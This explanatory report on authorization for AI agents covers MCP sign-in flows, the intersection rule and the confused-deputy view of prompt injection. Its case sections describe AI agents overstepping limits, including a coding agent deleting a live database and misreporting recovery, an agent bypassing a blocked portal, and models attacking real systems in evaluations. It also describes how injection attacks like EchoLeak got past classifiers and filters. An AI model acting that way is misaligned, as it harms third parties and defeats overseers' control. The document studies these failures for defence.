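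In the first two steps, the assistant discovers where to get a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) also requires the assistant to check that a server's description matches the address it came from. If an attacker's domain hosts a file describing the company's sign-in service, the assistant must discard it. This check doesn't protect an employee who connects to a malicious MCP server, because that server can list its own authorization server.

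When the server first refuses a request, it can name the scope needed, so that the assistant asks only for that. If the server doesn't name a scope, the assistant asks for every scope listed in the metadata file. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use. If a careless developer lists every scope, every new client will ask for all of them.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), an assistant identifies itself with an existing registration if it has one, or else with a Client ID Metadata Document. If neither is available, it can use Dynamic Client Registration, which is now deprecated. The assistant must use stored registration credentials only with the authorization server that issued them. Otherwise, an MCP server could name a new authorization server and collect the credentials of every client that switched to it.

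This use of a verifier and challenge is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and it protects the one-time code. Another program might intercept the code as it passes through the browser, but the authorization server won't issue a token without the verifier, which nobody can feasibly calculate from its hash. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a client to stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE. PKCE shows that the same program started and finished the sign-in, but it doesn't identify that program, so malware can still pose as the report assistant.

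The issuer check prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose the assistant uses twenty MCP servers, and an attacker controls the authorization server for one of them. When the assistant sends the employee there, the attacker redirects her browser to the company's real sign-in service, and she approves. The company's service returns a code, but the assistant recorded the attacker's server for this sign-in, so it sends the code there. PKCE doesn't help, because the assistant sends the verifier along with the code. With the issuer check, the assistant finds the company's identifier where it expected the attacker's and stops before sending the code or verifier.

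The release candidate announcement describes this kind of attack as more common where one client connects to many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July revision requires clients to make the comparison whenever the identifier is present. Authorization servers do not yet have to include the identifier, and if a server neither includes nor advertises it, the client proceeds without the comparison. The project expects to require servers to include the identifier in a later revision.

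The resource parameter and the audience check stop a token for one service from working at another. If the sales database accepted any token from the company's sign-in service, a compromised calendar server could use the token the assistant had sent it to read sales records. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls this "audience confusion" the most common exploit in production but gives no figures. The protection works only if the authorization server writes the intended audience into the token and the MCP server rejects tokens with any other audience. An MCP server also must not forward the assistant's token to a service behind it, and has to obtain a separate one.

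Suppose the employee asks the assistant to correct a typing error in one of the records. The assistant's token covers only reading, so the server refuses with status code 403 and names the missing scope. The assistant adds this scope to those it already had and sends the employee through the sign-in again. With this step-up procedure, the assistant doesn't need to request wide permissions at the start, and each added permission can leave its own record. A client should give up after a few failed attempts. Combining the old and new scopes keeps the assistant from losing permissions it still needs, but permission to edit records also stays in the token after the correction, and the procedure has no step for giving a scope back.

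### Servers without authorization, and local servers

The official Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional, so a remote server that accepts every caller still conforms. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live remote MCP servers in May 2026, and that 40.55% of them exposed tools without authentication. This is a vendor's summary of the study, and some of those servers may offer only public information, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

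Local MCP servers normally work differently. A local server is a program on the user's own computer that the AI application starts and exchanges text with directly. The specification advises these servers to take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The credential is often a key that a developer has pasted into a configuration file. The employee then sees no approval page, and the assistant goes through no step-up. The assistant can do whatever the key and the server's tools allow for as long as the key is valid.

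### When the company decides which servers an agent may reach

The standard flow leaves each decision to the user. In a company, every employee has to approve every server, and the security team has no central record of those approvals. An employee might also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

Enterprise-managed authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the access decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their work applications. In the process described in the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the employee signs in to the assistant with her company account, and the assistant receives an ID token. It sends this token to the identity provider and requests access to one MCP server. The identity provider checks the company's policy, including any rules about her groups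 and role. If the policy allows access, the identity provider returns a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). The assistant exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary access token at the MCP server's authorization server.

The service that owns the data still has some control, since its authorization server issues the final token. According to Anthropic's documentation, the server should first check the ID-JAG's issuer, signature, audience, client, expiry time and identification number. The identification number can reveal an attempt to use the same ID-JAG twice.

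An administrator can enable a server for the whole sales department, and each employee finds it connected when she first signs in. When an employee leaves the company, one change at the identity provider stops her agents from obtaining new tokens, although a service may accept tokens it has already issued until they expire. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic added it to Claude. Services that support it include Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

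Employees no longer see a separate approval page for each server. That saves them many clicks, and few people read such pages closely. But it also removes a chance for an employee to notice that her assistant is about to gain access to the payroll system. The identity provider's policy has to be correct for everyone, because no individual will be asked. The policy mostly governs which servers an agent can reach and with what scope, not whether the assistant should mail a particular summary to Alice today.

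### The intersection rule

Four parties now have a say in what the report assistant may do. The employee has her own permissions, whoever deployed the assistant gave it certain permissions, the task grant has its limits, and so does company policy. The assistant should be able to do only what all four allow. In set notation, where U, A, G and P are the permissions from these four sources, the effective authority E is their intersection:

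E = U ∩ A ∩ G ∩ P

The following table applies the rule to six operations. The employee works in the European sales office. She has asked the assistant to summarize "last quarter's approved records" for Alice, correct any errors, and use the outside analysis service if that helps.

| Operation | User | Agent | Task grant | Company policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read approved European records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
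| Mail the summary to Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read approved Asian records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Correct a sales record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Mail the summary to Bob | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Upload records to the outside service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Each of the four sources allows five of the six operations, but only two operations are allowed by all four. The request did not mention a region, so its wording covers the Asian records, but the employee has no access to them. She may upload records to the outside service, but company policy forbids agents from doing so.

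For amounts, the lowest limit applies. If the employee's limit is €5,000, the agent's own limit is €1,000, the policy allows agents €500 per purchase and the task grant is for €200, the agent may spend €200.

No single system usually has all four lists. The database stores the employee's region, the identity provider applies company policy, and the application around the model may be the only place with the task grant. This can still work if each system can refuse an operation independently, because only operations that pass every check go through. It fails when a check lacks the information it needs. For example, a database that cannot distinguish one employee's runs from another's cannot apply the "User" column.

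### Passing authority to sub-agents

The assistant passes its draft to the reviewing agent, which needs to check the figures against the records. The assistant has two permissions but hands on only the one for reading European records. The reviewing agent may have access to the Asian records for other work, but it must not use that access here. Its authority for this task is the intersection of what the assistant had, what the reviewing agent itself may do, and what the assistant handed on, which leaves one permission. If it asks a third agent to convert currencies and sends only the figures, that agent needs no access to the database. Under this rule, the number of permissions can never rise along the chain. Numerical limits need extra care because two sub-agents with €200 each could spend €400 between them, unless they share a count of what they spend.

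Token exchange, the standard that introduced the "act" field, is one way to pass on reduced authority. The reviewing agent sends the authorization server the token it received from the assistant and another that proves its own identity. The authorization server returns a new token for the database. Its "sub" field still names the employee, its "act" field names the reviewing agent, and a second "act" inside the first names the report assistant. Under the standard, the database must base its decision on the employee and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The standard leaves the scope of the new token to the authorization server's policy, so authority shrinks along the chain only if the server applies the intersection rule each time.

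Token exchange also requires a call to the authorization server for every hand-over. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2014, avoid this. They are attenuable tokens, meaning that any holder can add restrictions and no holder can remove them. They use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key:

1. The database creates a token with an identifier *n* and calculates the code s₀ = HMAC(K, n), where K is a secret key that only the database has. It gives *n* and s₀ to the report assistant.
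2. The assistant adds the restriction c₁, "European records only", and calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It passes *n*, c₁ and s₁ to the reviewing agent but keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The reviewing agent may add a further restriction c₂, "until 3 p.m.", and calculate s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) in the same way.
4. The database repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the code it received. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

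The reviewing agent can't remove "European records only" without s₀, which it never received, but it can add further restrictions without asking anyone. The restrictions apply only to this token, so they don't limit any separate key the agent has to the database. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its restrictions, unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder.

Delegation between organisations is harder, because they may describe their data differently. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and includes the user's limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with its formal interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. The exchange leaves a useful record, but the accounting agent's organisation still has to enforce the agreed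 limits.

### Signed payment mandates

A user can narrowly limit an agent's authority to make payments by cryptographically signing a payment mandate, which states what the agent may buy. A merchant or payment company can then check the mandate without trusting the agent. If the user instead gives the agent a card number and tells it to stay within a budget, that budget is only an instruction in the prompt.

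Google announced a design of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for a particular cart with its exact items and price. If she will be away, she signs a mandate with her conditions in advance. For example, the employee might authorize the agent to spend up to €200 on printer paper before Friday. If a prompt injection then led the agent to try to buy gift cards, the purchase would not match the mandate, and the merchant or payment company could refuse it.

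An agent has almost nothing to decide if the mandate specifies an exact cart, but if the mandate only sets conditions, the agent decides everything they don't mention. For example, it could spend €199 on poor paper from an unreliable seller, and every signature would still be valid.

### Consent once, actions later

The other grants have the same problem. OAuth was designed for applications whose behaviour the user could roughly predict when she pressed "Approve". Dissanayaka points out that an agent may act on that approval hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined.

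Suppose that in March the employee allowed the report assistant to read approved sales records and mail summaries to Alice. In June, Alice's firm is negotiating new prices with the company, and a summary of sales to other partners would strengthen the firm's position. The assistant prepares the summary as usual. Its renewed token has the right audience and scope, and all four sources in the intersection rule allow the mail. No check fails, but the employee would have objected if asked.

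Asking her before every action would catch this case, but people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Shorter grants help, because the March approval could have expired in April. Narrower grants help too, but they mean more interruptions. Dissanayaka proposes that the software around the agent check whether the user's consent is recent enough and whether a request for wider scope matches what she intended. A program can easily compare dates, but it would probably need a language model to judge what she intended, and that judgement could also be wrong.

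## The confused deputy and prompt injection

The report assistant mailed Alice the June summary because its permission was out of date and no check caught that, not because anyone deceived it. An outsider can also cause this kind of misuse deliberately, without stealing a credential. In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that someone leads into using its own authority for a person who lacks that authority.

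### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory, which Tymshare had given it special permission to write to.

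The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the directory, found that it was, and opened the file. The output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name, but finds no rule that would have worked. The directory contained other sensitive files, Tymshare might add more, and some people had a legitimate reason to write there. He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but its request to the operating system contained only a file name and could not specify which authority to use.

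Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. She could not give it one for the billing file because she would not have one.

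The report assistant fails in the same way if the sales database does not distinguish between the assistant's European and Asian runs, because the assistant then uses its own permission to fetch the other region's records. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user without access to the salary database asks for everyone's pay from an agent that has access. The intersection rule is meant to prevent this.

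Credential theft differs from the confused deputy problem. A thief who copies the assistant's access token can use it from his own program, so the Model Context Protocol specification covers token theft separately and addresses it through secure storage and short-lived tokens. A confused deputy keeps its token and makes the harmful request itself. Replacing the token would not help, because the assistant would misuse the new one in the same way. Insider abuse is also different, because the insider misuses her own authority, as when an employee sells a customer list that she is allowed to read.

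### Two forms of the problem in MCP

An MCP proxy server connects AI applications to an outside service, such as a customer database run by another company. The proxy often uses a single client identifier at that service for every application. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this to reuse a person's consent.

The employee connects the report assistant through the proxy and approves access on the outside service's consent page. The service leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy. If an attacker later registers his own application with the proxy and persuades her to follow a link, the service receives a request with the proxy's identifier. Because she has already approved the proxy, the service skips the consent page, and the proxy uses the consent she gave for the report assistant to complete the sign-in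 for the attacker's application.

To prevent this, the proxy must record which applications each user has approved and check that record before it contacts the outside service. For a new application, it must show its own consent page with the application's name, the permissions requested and the address where it will send the result. That address must match the registered one exactly. MCP's July 2026 revision requires such proxies to obtain consent for each dynamically registered client.

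*Token passthrough* happens when an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it to that service. Suppose an MCP server in front of the sales database limits each assistant to 500 records a day. The report assistant presents a token for the database, and the MCP server passes it on. The assistant could also use that token to contact the database directly and avoid the limit.

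Passthrough can also cause the database's log to attribute requests to the wrong program, and let a thief with a stolen token reach the data through the MCP server. The database may also rely on the MCP server to have validated the token when neither has done so. The remedy is the audience check and separate database token that MCP already requires.

Ordinary software can fix both problems because it only has to compare identifiers. The proxy compares the application with a list of approved ones, and the MCP server compares the token's audience with its own name. A sentence in a prompt has no comparable identifier to check.

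### The argument that prompt injection is an access-control failure

Prompt injection can look like a problem of bad input, which developers should solve by filtering text. The case for treating it as a failure of access control runs as follows:

1. An agent holds authority to read data or carry out actions.
2. Its choice of action depends on all the text it reads.
3. Outsiders write some of that text.
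4. The model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
5. Outsiders can therefore direct part of the agent's authority.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, comes to the same conclusion and calls prompt injection an authorization bypass. It recommends separately tracking who delegated authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. For example, an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, but the messages inside may come from anyone. An ordinary access check covers the permission but not the origin of the text that led to the request.

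Each step of the argument is open to challenge.

**The agent holds authority.** Even an assistant that only reads and summarises has authority worth misusing, because permission to read confidential records is valuable to an outsider who can get the contents out. A mail tool is the obvious way to do this, but an on-screen answer may also work. The answer can contain an image that the user's browser loads from another server, and the request for that image can carry data. Applying least privilege, so that the assistant has only the access its task requires, limits the damage.

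**An agent's choice of action depends on all the text it reads.** Developers can reduce this dependence considerably by letting only the user's request determine the agent's actions, for example by fixing the plan before the model reads any outside text. Such designs don't suit every task. The report assistant, for instance, learns that it needs exchange rates only by reading the records. Microsoft points out that people give a model text so that the text will influence the output. Much of that influence is harmless, and without it a model could not summarise anything.

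**Outsiders write some of the text an assistant reads.** They can therefore attack an assistant even if only a company's employees can use it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let outsiders extract a company's data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that an attacker needed only to send an employee an email.

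Outsiders also write many of the tools that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which typically means harmful instructions in a tool's description. This figure covers only the flagged servers, so it does not show how common the problem is among all MCP servers. A company could block all text and tools from outsiders, but then its assistant could not read an email from a partner.

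**The model does not reliably separate instructions from data.** Better models could do this more reliably. Developers train models to prioritise trusted instructions, and they mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, surrounds the text with random delimiters, inserts a special character between the words or encodes the whole text.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that trained priorities reduce the risk without eliminating it, and notes that most evaluations tested models alone, not deployed agents. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. The argument requires only that the model fail occasionally, because an attacker can send many emails at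 almost no cost.

Even a model that recognised every instruction would not solve the problem. Suppose the employee tells the assistant to deal with Alice's latest email, in which she asks for the summary broken down by country and for some figures that the company has not approved. The employee wants the assistant to follow the first request and ignore the second. Both are instructions from the same outsider, so the assistant can only distinguish them by comparing each with what the employee allowed.

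The conclusion therefore holds for most agents that read outside text, but the word "part" is important because an outsider can direct only the authority the agent has at that moment.

### Where the comparison with the compiler breaks down

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines a confused deputy more narrowly, using the term only where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. In a typical prompt injection, the user has the permission and the outsider who wrote the injected text lacks it. *Silent Egress* (2026) accepts the comparison but notes that prompt injection makes it unclear what the principal intended, while in traditional cases it is unclear which principal the deputy is serving. The report assistant works for the employee throughout, but the model may treat a request to send Bob a copy as part of what she wants.

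In practice, the more important difference is that Tymshare could repair its compiler. Its programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the correct authority to each. An agent's developer cannot do this, because the model chooses the tool, the recipient and the content after reading everything. If the assistant held separate capabilities for mailing Alice and Bob, an injected sentence could influence which one the model used. If it held only the capability for Alice, it could not mail Bob, but the sentence could still influence what it told Alice.

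David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that they may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Microsoft likewise advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed, grant agents privileges only when needed, and revoke them after each use.

David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After opening an email from Alice, who has no access to the sales database, the report assistant could do only what she may do, so an injection could gain her nothing. However, the assistant could no longer look up the answer to an honest question from her, and the company may have bought it to answer such questions.

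### Why correct authentication does not help

Suppose a retrieved document contains a request to send the summary to Bob, and the model complies. The employee has signed in, the assistant's certificate is genuine, and its token has the right audience and permission to send mail. Every authentication check correctly confirms that the report assistant is calling on behalf of this employee. But none of the checks covers the author of the request, who triggered the call without needing any credentials.

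Correct authentication can make a prompt injection attack more convincing. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that, hijacked by an injected prompt, sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

The company could also authenticate the documents by letting the assistant read only signed email from known partners. This would keep out strangers, but Alice might forward text someone else wrote, or an attacker might take over her account. A signature shows where a message came from, but the model can still mistake its contents for part of the employee's request.

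For this reason, Surapani and colleagues describe authentication as necessary but insufficient. Authorization can do more if the decision takes the details of the task into account. For example, a mail tool that checks recipients against the task's list would block the message to Bob.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could exploit this access by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and the instructions caused data from those documents to leave the company without the employee clicking on anything.

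The attack misused Copilot's permission to read the employee's data for her. Copilot placed an outsider's email and internal documents in one prompt, and the most important missing check was one to stop the email from determining what happened to the documents. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". Ravia compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged program to reach protected resources, which is essentially Hardy's confused deputy problem.

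Copilot had several other defences, and each had a gap. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the email because its instructions appeared to address a human reader. A filter meant to remove external links missed some link formats. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would itself contact outside servers.

Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes changes that remove certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. It adds that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, which come closest to supplying the missing check. The case study relies on public information and does not reproduce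 the attack.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so the flaw is evidence only that such an attack was possible.

Microsoft's vulnerability record, which GCVE republishes, classifies the weakness as injection, meaning a failure to neutralise special elements in text that another component will process. This definition fits the link filter's failure quite well but fits the email less well, because the email's instructions were ordinary sentences with no special elements to neutralise.

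A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. In EchoLeak, the user's browser made the request that carried the data out, but in ShadowLeak the agent made it from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in their controlled tests.

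### Manus and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Manus is an agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code on a server. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with hidden instructions. Manus warned the user about the instructions, but the researchers concluded that the agent had already started to follow them when a security mechanism interrupted it.

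The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of test code in another email. Manus decoded and ran it, and warned the user only afterwards. The attack misused Manus's permission to run code, and there was no barrier between the contents of an email and the part of the system that executes programs. Meta fixed the flaw through its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*.

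A flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, combined a confused deputy with credential theft. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs could use a single prompt to make an agent request temporary credentials from an internal cloud service. The agent had access to that service and gave the credentials to an unauthorized person. An attacker with those credentials would no longer need to deceive the agent.

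AgentCore's default role, the set of permissions it gave each agent, was too broad. The stolen credentials therefore gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations with users. Two checks were missing, one on requests to the internal service and one to confine each agent to its own resources.

Zenity reported the flaw to Amazon in December 2025. By February 2026, Amazon had switched AgentCore entirely to a newer version of the internal service, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. Until then, anyone who found another way to get an agent's credentials could have reached the other agents.

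## Agents that exceed their authority without being attacked

In EchoLeak and the Manus tests, an outsider wrote the text that misdirected the agent. An agent can also exceed its authority without being deceived, because an action it isn't authorized to take would help it finish the task. OpenAI's post on preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release lists two ways the model's hacking skills could lead to severe harm: malicious users could exploit them, or the model itself could act without authorization.

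### Reach and permission

An agent's reach is every action that would succeed if the agent tried it, while its permission covers only the actions that the intersection rule allows. Reach depends on network connections, credentials and other people's mistakes, so it can grow without anyone deciding to extend it. If an administrator forgets to restrict access to a folder, the report assistant can read the folder even though nobody gave it permission.

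A successful request therefore shows only that the agent had access to something, not that it was allowed to use it. Similarly, finding a colleague's office unlocked doesn't give someone permission to read the papers on the desk. An agent has to work out such limits from the user's request and its context, and it can be too permissive or too strict. If the report assistant treated everything the employee hadn't mentioned as forbidden, it could not look up an exchange rate.

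### The key in the shared file

Suppose a colleague has moved the March records to a table that the report assistant's token doesn't cover, so the database refuses the assistant access. In a shared folder it is allowed to read, the assistant finds old setup notes containing a working administrator key. It could use the key to open the table and complete the summary. Nobody planted the key, and no text tells the assistant to use it.

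One view, which might be called the credential view, is that a valid credential authorises the act. The database's owner decided what the key gives access to, and the database accepts it from anyone who presents it. The grant view is that only the user's grant can authorise the act. The key works, but neither the employee nor the company has authorised the assistant to do this.

A working credential doesn't by itself give the assistant authority to use it. Many services treat it as if it did, which is reasonable because it spares them from guessing at anyone's intentions. Hardy's capabilities also combine access and authority in one object, but they are safe because someone who holds the authority passes them on deliberately, and nobody passed this key to the assistant. US law doesn't treat a working credential as sufficient either, as the Ninth Circuit's Facebook ruling showed.

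The two views agree unless a credential carries more authority than the user granted. The grant view is hard to apply because grants are vague. If the employee had written "do whatever you need to get the March figures", her words might seem to cover the administrator key. The intersection rule would still exclude it, since she isn't an administrator. If she were the administrator and had put the key in the task's folder, the assistant could reasonably suspect that she meant it to use the key. It should still ask, because asking takes a minute and an administrator key can delete the database.

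Under the credential view, the only remedy is to limit what the agent can reach, by keeping keys out of shared files and making them expire quickly. The grant view also requires the agent to stop and report when it is refused. The services involved need some record of the task grant too, because otherwise the database's log will show ordinary access by an administrator.

The views also differ on who is to blame. On the credential view, whoever left the key in the folder is at fault, and the company running the assistant can say that the assistant used only access it had. On the grant view, that person was careless, but the company is still responsible for the unauthorized use, and the developer is responsible for an agent that treats access as permission.

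A similar case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. The token was for GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI classed the reuse as an unsanctioned action because it involved real accounts outside the test network and the task did not require it. AISI did so even though the token was valid, so it in effect applied the grant view.

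### A deleted database and a government portal

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent had access to the live database throughout, so both limits existed only as text in its instructions.

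Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware adds that Replit promised to enforce code freezes in future. Most of these changes limit what the agent can affect. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generated it after the event.

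The other case occurred in June 2026, while OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. An agent requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records. The agent also used three other government sites, which it was authorized to access.

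Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. He complained that OpenAI, which had known of the activity since August, told the government only on 10 September. The Australian investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

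The portal refused the agent's request, which is about as clear a limit as a computer system can set. The portal's protection was evidently weak as well, because the agent could still reach the files.

### Evaluations that reached the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed, after a review of 141,006 test runs, that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The prompts did not state which systems were in scope. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products.

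| Model | What it reached | What it took or changed | After signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, then a security company's systems | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and took credentials | Continued, stating that it was in a simulation |
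| An internal research model | Another company's application | Gained unauthorized access | Stopped |

Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but in September it largely withdrew that judgement. Its new assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, and describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. The company also regretted using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The revision deserves some weight because the earlier account was more flattering to Anthropic's products.

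Much of the new evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, edit the information it sees and check whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 continued its attack when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, even though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from the run, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to interpret these results as signs of a real system.

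Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real, but assumed the company was in scope because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often. The internal model's good behavior may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

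OpenAI had a nearly identical incident with the same testing partner, Irregular. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, the test was again connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model broke into the site. Models from two developers failed in the same way in the same faulty set-up, which suggests that the set-up was much of the cause.

### AISI's tests

AISI's July test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used the abandoned token, was different because its prompt did define a scope. It listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that block hacking, but it had not said what they were allowed to use the internet for.

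AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project unconnected with the test, but the project's maintainer refused the code.

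The developer and blogger Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no classifiers. AISI itself called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

Anthropic and AISI both published investigations of this incident on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0–13%, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

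AISI found no such benefit from a warning. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to say that the target was a real person outside the test, and the attack rate did not fall. The results may not conflict, because the two teams used different set-ups and Anthropic's own figures show how much the timing of a warning matters. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. AISI found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models.

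In September, AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the cyber classifiers were off and language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that others will install. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed one 29.2% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

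AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked for permission. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified some attacks on the grounds that nothing prohibited them.

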